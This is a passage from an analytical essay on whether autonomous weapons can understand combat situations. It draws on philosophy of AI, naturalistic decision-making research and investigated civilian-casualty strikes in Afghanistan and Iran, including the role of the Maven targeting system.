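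It's less clear that a weapon would need such experiences to tell who is a target. A childless soldier can recognise a mother's fear, and a vet can recognise pain in a horse, so recognising a concern doesn't require sharing all of it. But the soldier and the vet have bodies that feel fear and pain, so these cases don't refute Dreyfus, and nobody has established how much of a concern one must share to recognise it.

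### Suchman on the rule of distinction

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox, brought a related argument into the debate on weapons. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect only events such as button presses, which it compared with a plan for the job. If someone misunderstood an instruction but still pressed the button the plan called for, the system continued as normal, whereas a person in the room would have heard the confusion. Suchman concluded that plans help people find their way through a task but do not determine what they do at each step.

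Suchman's briefing for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), applied this to the law of war. Military rules are deliberately vague, she argued, because nobody can know the exact conditions of combat in advance. Soldiers must work out on the spot whether a rule fits the case, and the vagueness helps those with the right competence. In her account, a machine's designers must specify the conditions for each action unambiguously, but the law doesn't provide suitable conditions to specify. *Additional Protocol I* essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and no sensor detects that a person lacks combatant status.

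Suchman also drew on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software planned for the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Tests can show that software meets its specification, but showing that the specification suits the conditions of use takes repeated trials in something close to those conditions. She thinks such trials are impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. In combat, opponents also work hard to defeat the designers' assumptions about them.

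This last part of the argument is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on how the software works. The part about unambiguous conditions applies mainly to hand-written rules. Suchman tried to extend it to learning algorithms in a footnote, arguing that they still need data in specified formats. But video is a specified format too, and the crew of a remotely piloted drone manage to understand the street through much the same video, so the format alone doesn't seem to rule out understanding.

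Her conclusion also goes further than her evidence. She describes her argument as empirical rather than one of principle, and reports that nobody has made progress in getting machines to grasp open-ended situations, but she also thinks the problem is unsolvable. A lack of progress by 2016 supports the understanding objection to present-day machines, but not the claim that machines could never understand situations. Her argument concerns people as targets and sets aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices.

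### Seeing what matters morally

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. They drew on Dreyfus and on a tradition in ethics, associated with John McDowell, in which a good person's knowledge is partly the ability to see what a situation calls for. Two soldiers may both accept that they must spare civilians, while only one sees that the rule covers the woman in front of them. Purves and his colleagues pointed out that even philosophers who base ethics on rules agree that applying the rules takes sensitivity and judgement.

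However, much of what goes wrong in the toy gun case is a factual error, because the weapon mistakes a plastic rifle for a real one. The claim about moral judgement adds most where the facts are clear and something still counts against shooting. George Orwell described such a moment in the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell was swayed by a detail that nobody drafting a targeting code would have thought to include. He did not fire, because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

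MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it and, by implication, automating the law of war. Orwell's story could support his argument, since a soldier free to spare an enemy on impulse may also kill on impulse. Applying rules uniformly would prevent some acts of mercy and some murders, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

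Turing's reply works here too. People learn moral perception from upbringing, example and correction rather than from a code, so the lack of a code doesn't show that a machine trained on examples could never pick out the same cases. Purves and his colleagues also argued that such machines would not act for the right reasons, but that is a separate moral objection, like Brehm's. They accepted that their reasons against autonomous weapons could be outweighed, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

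### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculating, classifying and matching patterns, which computers already do superbly. Judgment, in his sense, requires a system to treat its internal picture as answerable to a real world beyond it, to care whether the picture is right, and to take responsibility for acting on it. He thought that neither deep learning nor any other approach yet proposed would produce judgment, but this leaves open whether someone could one day build a machine that has it.

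A paper Smith wrote in the 1980s describes a good test case. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was then in New York. The computers had calculated correctly, but from a model of the world that left out the moon. The officers cared whether missiles were really coming, so they did not treat the computers' result as conclusive.

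Caring probably explains why they looked further, but Khrushchev's whereabouts made the attack implausible, and an indifferent machine could have checked those. Smith's defenders can answer that someone would first have had to think of including his travel plans, which is the frame problem again. The practical question is whether systems with nothing at stake will keep failing when the decisive fact is one nobody foresaw. If they stop failing, the only remaining objection to their indifference will be moral.

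## How do experienced soldiers read a combat situation?

Psychologists have studied whether skilled people decide in the way Dreyfus described, starting with firefighters. In 1985 the US Army funded the psychologist Gary Klein to find out how people make life-and-death decisions in seconds. The first fire chief he interviewed told him "I don't make decisions", according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), which Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, published. Klein had expected commanders in a hurry to compare two options instead of many, but they usually seemed to compare none. His work helped start naturalistic decision-making, a field that studies how people use experience to make decisions in settings such as fires, warships and hospital wards.

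### What the interviews can show

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then arranged the events on a timeline and went through them again, asking what the officer had noticed, known and wanted at each point. They counted a "decision point" wherever someone could have acted differently, even if the officer had seen no alternative and the interviewers had to suggest one.

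| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do | 127 | 81% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Invented an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

The officers estimated that 132 of the 156 decisions took less than a minute. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one oil pumping station fire that burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought.

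These interviews are a good way to find out what experts pay attention to. They are weaker evidence about how the mind works, because an officer who remembers considering one option may have rejected others without noticing. Klein and colleagues accept that introspection gives no direct access to thought, and they did not formally test whether two analysts would code an interview the same way. The 81% also depends on how many unnoticed alternatives the analysts chose to count, since each one adds to the total for recognition. The study did not assess whether the officers decided well.

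Chess offers a better test of whether experts' first ideas are good. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) describes an experiment in which 16 skilled players thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had judged only about one in six of the legal moves playable, but 41 of the 64 moves the players thought of first met that standard. In another experiment, players had about six seconds per move instead of more than two minutes. The strongest players blundered no more often, while the blunder rate of weaker players rose from 11% to 25%. An expert's first idea therefore tends to be good, at least in a game where players soon find out who won.

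### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. It starts when someone recognises a situation as typical of a kind they know. Recognition then supplies four things:

- **Cues** worth watching. At a plastics factory, an officer knew that the smoke should turn white within a minute if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. It didn't, so he looked further inside.
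- **Expectations** about what will happen next.
- **Goals** that make sense. At an apartment building, the commander was trying to put out a fire until he saw smoke coming from the eaves, and then he switched to getting people out.
- **A typical action**, which in the simplest case the person carries out at once.

When events don't match expectations, the person has to work out what is going on. One fire officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The water had little effect, and the house was strangely quiet and very hot. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed less than a minute after they left. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought the cue was the mismatch with ordinary house fires.

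If the situation is clear but the action might fail, the person imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls mental simulation, and then goes ahead, adjusts the plan or moves on to the next idea. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from a sign support under a highway overpass. In under a minute, he imagined fitting two standard harnesses, saw that both could injure her, and chose a firefighter's ladder belt instead. She was so slender that she slipped out of the belt, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

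The model gives a practical answer to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking. People stop at the first option that seems workable, so they sometimes miss a better one. Like Dreyfus's account, the model doesn't explain how the brain finds that first option.

### From fires to unknown aircraft

Kaempf, Klein and two colleagues published a similar study in 1996 of officers on US Navy Aegis cruisers, warships with a computerised air-defence system. Most of the incidents they studied were real encounters with forces that might have been hostile. According to Klein's summary, the researchers examined 103 attempts by officers to work out what was happening. In 87% of them the officers matched features of the contact to a known type, and in 12% they built a story to explain the evidence. One such story was that an aircraft was flying an erratic course because it was a lost helicopter looking for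 its carrier.

The researchers also examined 78 choices of action. Officers acted without deliberately evaluating the action in 78% of these and used mental simulation in 18%. Both count as recognition in the model. Officers compared options in only 4%, or about three decisions.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, report that commanders mostly chose among tactics already laid down under their rules of engagement. They needed skill to recognise which tactic fitted the situation. Klein and colleagues made the same point about firefighting, noting that a rule to evacuate firefighters when they are in danger is useless to anyone who can't recognise the danger.

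In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided this skill, which she called situation awareness, into three levels:

1. Perception of the relevant elements, such as a radar contact's position, speed and height.
2. Comprehension of what they mean together, such as that the contact is an airliner on its usual route.
3. Projection of what will happen next, such as that it will keep climbing and pass overhead.

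A mistake at one level can carry through to the next. The understanding objection is mostly about the second and third levels, which include knowing why the mother is running.

### HMS Gloucester and the missile

In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraqi forces in Kuwait fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the American battleship Missouri. Michael Riley, the air-defence officer on the British destroyer Gloucester, saw a contact leave the coast on his radar. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning from missions along much the same route and at a similar speed, often with their identification transponders switched off. His radar did not show height. Riley still felt almost at once that the contact was a missile. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island quotes an Associated Press report that Gloucester fired two missiles less than 50 seconds after detecting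 the threat. One scored a direct hit, and the Silkworm came down about 700 yards from Missouri.

Riley couldn't explain how he had known. He thought the contact had accelerated, but the recordings showed that it hadn't. Klein later studied the case and proposed that the real cue was height. The missile flew lower than the A-6s, so it emerged from the radar clutter along the coast later and farther out than they did. This contact would have seemed wrong from the start to someone who had watched many A-6s appear. If Klein is right, Riley noticed a break in a familiar pattern, as the fire officer did, but gave the wrong reason for his judgment.

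This story is weak evidence that such intuitions are reliable, though people often tell it to show what human intuition can do. It is famous because Riley was right, and an officer who felt equally sure about a returning A-6 would have killed its crew. A computer could also detect the cue, since a radar system can record how far from the coast each contact first appears, but it is harder to know in advance that this distance will matter.

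### USS Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and they mistook it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but members of the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them. The computers had recorded the climb correctly. The crew's error therefore began at Endsley's first level, with a wrong belief about the airliner's height, which made an attack seem more likely. An attack also fitted what they expected, because they were already in a battle and knew that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas. In *Sources of Power*, Klein describes how people who have settled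 on an explanation keep patching it and lose track of how much contrary evidence they have explained away.

The US Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. In its simulations, experienced teams made similar mistakes. Morrison and colleagues report that officers confused the numbers of different radar tracks, remembered climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The researchers designed displays to counter these mistakes, with an arrow showing changes in height and a list of the evidence for and against the current assessment. With an early version, eight expert teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early on and took more defensive action against imminent threats.

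The Vincennes case casts doubt on the assumption that a human decision-maker brings understanding to the decision. The recorded height and the transponder code were both good reasons to hold fire, and a simple software rule based on them would have favoured doing so. But the rule would also have to handle a fighter that was climbing or sending a false code, so the case doesn't show that it would be safe in general.

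### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, so he and Klein expected to disagree when they began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They instead agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions: the surroundings must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

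Some nurses who care for newborn babies could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and they then learned from the tests whether they had been right. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgement.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as a setting where good moves reliably improve the odds of success but don't guarantee it. They also stress that professionals can be expert at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be excellent with accounts but poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, a soldier may be expert at spotting a likely ambush site but not at telling who is a civilian.

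Judgements about civilians often seem to fail both conditions. Uniforms are useful cues, but fighters who don't wear them have good reason to behave like civilians. Feedback is even scarcer. When a soldier lets someone walk past and nothing happens, he seldom learns whether that person was harmless or a fighter on his way home. A soldier who shoots someone from a distance may never find out who it was. If the unit records everyone it kills as an enemy, every decision to fire will look correct in its records.

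In some settings, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave the disease to the people he suspected. A patrol that treats a neighbourhood as hostile can likewise provoke the hostility it expected.

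Soldiers get much better feedback about what is normal. A patrol that walks the same street every day sees hundreds of mothers, children and traders, and soon learns how they usually behave. Riley had watched the A-6s in much the same way. An experienced soldier's sense that something is out of place is therefore probably more reliable than the same soldier's conclusion that someone is an enemy. The fire officer didn't need to know what was wrong, because leaving the house was the safe choice in any case. An oddity can also give a soldier good reason to take cover or look again, but it doesn't establish that anyone is a lawful target.

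### Rules or patterns?

Dreyfus was right that experts don't work mainly from explicit rules. Among the 156 decisions in the fire study, Klein and colleagues could not find one that followed a rule a complete novice could safely have applied without understanding the context, as the Dreyfus brothers had predicted with their five stages of skill. But Klein's experts do more conscious thinking than the brothers' experts, because they stop to diagnose what is puzzling and to imagine how a plan might fail.

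The research gives Dreyfus less support on machines. Kahneman and Klein endorse the definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", which comes from Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer whom Dreyfus attacked. Systems that learn from data also recognise patterns without anyone writing down the rules, and they can be more consistent than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. Statistical methods did better than professionals in 63 of the studies and worse in eight.

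But a statistical method needs a reliable record of the right answers, and in war there is often no such record of who was a civilian. A system trained on soldiers' past judgements about who was a fighter would also learn their undiscovered mistakes.

As well as matching features, the naval officers built stories to work out what was happening. They did so in only 12% of their attempts, but Klein reports that this was the key part of the decision in several incidents. A machine that matched features as well as they did could identify most contacts correctly and still fail when the evidence fitted no familiar type.

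## How have human-controlled strikes misread civilians?

The naval officers explained puzzling radar contacts by making up stories, a skill that can go badly wrong. In Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, American crews watched civilians for hours and took one detail after another as a sign that the civilians were attackers. At Minab in 2026, the mistake had been made years before the war began. People approved the target in all three strikes, so the cases are evidence of what human control can be like in practice.

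### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack, and their intelligence suggested it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August they saw a white Corolla at a compound they had linked to the group and followed it for about eight hours with up to six drones.

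The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American charity. The New York Times later retraced his day using interviews with his colleagues and security camera footage from his office. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, also investigated the strike, and in January 2023 the newspaper obtained 66 partly redacted pages of that investigation through a lawsuit. The two accounts show how far the analysts' interpretation was from the facts.

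| What the analysts saw | What they took it to mean | The likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car stopped at a suspect compound | The driver belonged to Islamic State | Ahmadi was picking up colleagues and a laptop on his way to work |
| It took an erratic route | He was trying to evade surveillance | He was driving colleagues around on the charity's business |
| Men carefully loaded large, heavy objects | They were handling explosives | They were loading containers of water for Ahmadi's family, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped |
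| A second blast seemed to follow the strike | The car had contained a bomb | A propane tank had caught fire, if there was a second blast at all |

Shortly before five in the afternoon, a missile hit the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home. It killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike that autumn. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

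A hypothetical calculation shows how much this bias can mislead analysts. Suppose they initially think a driver has a 10% chance of being a bomber, then see five separate behaviors, each of which they consider twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. If aid workers do all five things just as often as bombers, the probability should still be 10%. An analyst needs to be familiar with Kabul to judge how often aid workers do these things. The white Corolla, for example, is about the most common car there.

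Some of the contrary evidence was on the video. Said reported that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. Anyone at the charity could also have explained the stops and the containers, but by then American troops had withdrawn to the airport and saw Kabul mostly from the air.

General Said recommended assigning someone on the strike team to argue against the prevailing view. This seems sensible, but a sceptic who knew no more about Kabul than the rest of the team might have struggled to guess that the containers held water.

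### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was searching the village of Khod. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that a Taliban commander was gathering fighters nearby. A gunship crew noticed vehicles some distance away flashing their headlights, and a Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada took over tracking them. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their assessments to the drone crew.

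The three vehicles were carrying more than two dozen people, including shopkeepers, students and families with children. They were travelling together because the road was dangerous.

The Los Angeles Times obtained a transcript of the drone crew's conversations and published a reconstruction in 2011. The crew had trouble finding any weapons. A warm shape on one man might have been a rifle, or just the place where he had been sitting, and one of the crew admitted, "I was hoping we could make a rifle out." When the travellers stopped to pray, the camera operator took it as confirmation that they were the enemy force, because "that's what they do". A colleague predicted that they were about to do something "nefarious". Dawn prayer is a daily duty for Muslims, so it is almost no evidence of whether an Afghan is a fighter.

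Then the screeners reported a possible child. The camera operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The screeners eventually counted 21 men of military age and two possible children, and the pilot passed this on to the special forces team. The team asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew answered that they thought early teens. Someone said that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous.

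This exchange matters more than the prayers because small children were the best available evidence that the group was civilian. Families on a journey usually take toddlers with them, but fighters on their way to an attack seldom do. Once the possible children were described as adolescents, their presence was quite consistent with a hostile group.

The special forces team also mistook the convoy's change of direction for an attempt to outflank them. By the time helicopters attacked, the convoy had turned away from Khod and was roughly 12 kilometres from the team. Estimates of the number killed range from 15 to 23. Village elders gave the higher figure, which included two boys aged three and four.

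Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts in the region, whose staff had the information to question the crew's assessment but didn't.

### Minab, February 2026

The error at Minab did not start with anyone reading behaviour. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was a lawful target. Just Security dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three public entrances. It also got blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

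The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon with intelligence on foreign militaries, kept the old classification. Officers at Central Command reportedly used it to draw up the coordinates. According to The New York Times (2026), Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which may help explain why nobody corrected the entry.

One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. But the analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an American official similarly says that an analyst had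 identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets did not know of it.

This was an example of the persistence assumption. The building would be treated as military unless somebody entered the fact that it no longer was, and nobody had to confirm its status each year.

There were later chances to catch the mistake. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people usually review a target from a list prepared before a war again in the last day or two before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask. Specialists can also check the intelligence behind a target on request, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested this.

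Three sources gave CNN a harsher account, reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's own target-development software contained alerts about the need to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If they are right, the unconnected note explains why the planners didn't know that the building was a school, but not why they didn't check.

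Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Such teams belonged to a wider programme that had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

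Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck the school. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second hit. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, reports that a teacher who survived said the two hit less than a minute apart. If so, nobody could have looked at the result of the first missile in time to stop the second.

The death toll is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 156 to 168. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, and Just Security's early figure was at least 165. In April the local prosecutor revised the official total to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and its upper estimate is 168, according to the Associated Press. The Airwars list of names is probably the best minimum, because it doesn't rely solely on the Iranian government's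 account.

The Pentagon had still not published its review by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the review back until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Much of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have had a stake in who was blamed.

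### What part did Maven play?

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program and can suggest targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target the AI has detected, compares the weapons available nearby and orders the strike. With the system's help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

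People dispute whether it contributed to the Minab strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. The base was a fixed site of a kind that people had put on target lists for decades, while the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school.

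Bloomberg's September report gave AI a larger role. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the findings it summarises. Those findings list overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that human reviewers have missed.

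These accounts can be reconciled. Overreliance on Maven could have mattered even if Maven didn't pick the school, because people who believe that software has checked the data have less reason to check it themselves. Just Security raised a similar concern in March, that a tool fed with old target codes could give those codes a "false aura of analytical confidence".

CNN's account that staff dismissed warnings about old intelligence is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply waiting for the software to warn them. Perhaps the alerts concerned the age of the data in general, while the staff expected Maven to detect that this particular entry was wrong. The unpublished review may settle this. For now, the best-supported reading is that people created the false label and failed to correct it, and that AI helped them act on it faster than they could check it.

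### How the errors compare

More observation would probably have prevented the Minab strike, because one recent photograph of the building showed a playground. Observation helped much less in Afghanistan, where the crews had hours of video. Most of what they saw was as consistent with an innocent errand as with an attack, but they treated it as evidence of an attack.

The people controlling these strikes lacked knowledge of ordinary life in the places they were watching. Families without a water supply carry water home, and people on dangerous roads travel in groups. This kind of common sense is partly local. A drone operator in Nevada could probably interpret a family's behaviour in an American car park at a glance but still misread the same family on a road in Uruzgan.

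This ignorance also makes confirmation bias worse. Someone who can't think of an innocent explanation interprets each ambiguous detail as evidence for the hostile one.

Stale data is a different problem, and an old one. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. The planners at Minab had enough common sense to recognise a school without a subtle grasp of Iranian life, but nobody applied it to a current picture of the building.

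### Would a machine have done better?

The understanding objection often relies on human understanding, which the Vincennes case showed may be missing when it is needed. The ship's crew had only minutes to decide, but the crews watching Kabul and Uruzgan had hours and still misread what they saw. They worked from the kind of video an autonomous weapon would have, without the sounds and conversations a soldier in the street could hear.

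A machine would not necessarily have done better. Software would have started from the same tip about a white Corolla, the same radio intercepts and the same label on the naval base. It could have updated probabilities without bias, but only if someone had given it data on how often innocent people in Kabul load heavy containers into cars.

Defenders of the objection can also point out that a screener saw children in Uruzgan and an analyst recognised the school, but the people around them lost or discounted these observations. An autonomous weapon with no screeners would have nobody to notice such things, unless its own software could.

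Simple checks might have helped more than either kind of decision-maker. A rule to hold fire whenever anyone reports a possible child would have delayed the Uruzgan strike, at least until someone resolved the report. It might have prevented the Kabul strike too, if a detector had picked out the child in the last two minutes. Neither the rule nor the detector requires understanding why the children are there. For Minab, according to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the target list with public services such as Google Maps. That would probably have flagged the school.

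This evidence is a good argument for software that can stop a strike but a much weaker one for software that chooses strikes, because a detector gives no warning when it misses a child.

### What the cases cannot show about error rates

People remember these three strikes because they went wrong and someone investigated them. They don't show how often a crew watched a car for hours, realised that the driver was harmless and left him alone, or how many similar mistakes never came to light. Two weeks before the Pentagon admitted its error in Kabul, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Without the cameras at Ahmadi's office, officials might still describe it as a success.

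Even large totals of civilian deaths don't show how often strikes misidentify civilians. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Calculating an error rate would also require the number of strikes and a way to separate mistaken identity from expected harm to bystanders. The total also depends on which deaths the Pentagon recognises, and it excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

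A single case like Minab can't establish how often strikes misidentify their targets. If the school was the only misidentified target among the first day's 1,000, the error rate was 0.1%. If there were nine other untraced errors, the rate was 1%, which would mean about 130 mistakes among the 13,000 targets struck in the first month. Nobody outside the military can say which figure is closer, and the military may not know either. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse."

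Direct comparisons of people and machines are rare. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which human analysts correctly recognised objects such as tanks in images 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. AI has improved a great deal since then. The figures are also of little use for judging the Kabul case, where the analysts saw the containers and the difficulty was knowing what was in them.

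## How is hostile intent judged at a checkpoint?

The analysts who followed the white Corolla in Kabul had eight hours to work out what it was carrying, but a soldier at a checkpoint may have seven seconds to decide whether a car he has never seen before is a threat.

Under the 2005 US standing rules of engagement, troops may fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, defined as "the threat of imminent use of force". An attack is usually easy to recognise, but soldiers must infer hostile intent from behaviour. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) criticised the rules for giving soldiers little help with this. The only guidance on "imminent" was that it does not necessarily mean immediate, which widens what a soldier may treat as a threat.

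### From first sight to lethal fire

Escalation of force is a series of graduated steps, from signals to warning shots to lethal fire. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-07.6* (2015), a manual on protecting civilians, gives it two purposes: to answer clear hostile intent with the least force that will work, and to find out whether there is any hostile intent. The second is more common at a checkpoint, where a driver who keeps coming after each warning looks more and more like an attacker.

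Sergeant Graham Phillips, an Iraq veteran, described the sequence to the Harvard clinic:

1. A car approaches the checkpoint and does not stop.
2. The soldiers point their weapons' lasers at the road in front of it, then at the windscreen. This usually stopped the car.
3. They fire a warning shot off to one side.
4. They shoot at the engine block.
5. They shoot at the windscreen.

One official version also includes a "split-second" pause to look at the car again before anyone shoots to disable or kill.

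The car's speed determines how much of this is possible. Suppose the soldiers first see and signal to a car at 200 metres and need it to stop 50 metres away. The table is based on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road.

| Speed | Time before the car reaches the 50-metre line | Time the driver has to notice a signal and still stop at the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
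| 80 km/h | 6.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 10.8 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| 30 km/h | 18.0 seconds | 15.9 seconds |

At 80 km/h, a driver who notices the soldiers after four seconds will cross the line even if he brakes as hard as he can, so crossing it is almost no evidence of his intent. A speed bump that slows him to 30 km/h before he comes into view gives him about four times as long to notice them.

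### Why an innocent driver may not stop

A driver may not know that there is a checkpoint. Human Rights Watch (2003) described a father driving in the dark who saw no signs or lights and came too close to soldiers of the 1st Armored Division. They shot and killed him and three of his children.

Soldiers told the Harvard clinic about drivers who had faulty brakes, weren't wearing their glasses, couldn't hear warning shots because the car radio was on, were talking on the phone, or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. The signals can also fail. Few American soldiers could shout in Arabic, and a raised fist, which means "freeze" to a trained soldier, might look like a greeting or a threat to anyone else. A driver who hears shots without seeing who fired them may speed up to get away.

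American troops in Iraq recorded more than 600 escalation-of-force incidents in eight weeks of early 2006, according to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006). Over 70% happened in daytime, so darkness was not the main cause. About 5% of the incidents killed an Iraqi civilian and 11% injured one.

Nobody has a reliable total of checkpoint deaths in Iraq, partly because the military did not track these incidents at first. Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in '05* (2006) reported an official figure of 350 deaths for 2005, but military logs that WikiLeaks later released contain nearly 300. For the year to mid-2007, the army counted 429 civilians killed or wounded and the logs 567, according to Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*, so neither record seems complete. Truthout's *Iraq* reported that the logs contain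 832 deaths at checkpoints and around convoys, including Iraqi soldiers and police. Over the same period, 120 insurgents died in checkpoint incidents, at most about one in seven of the dead.

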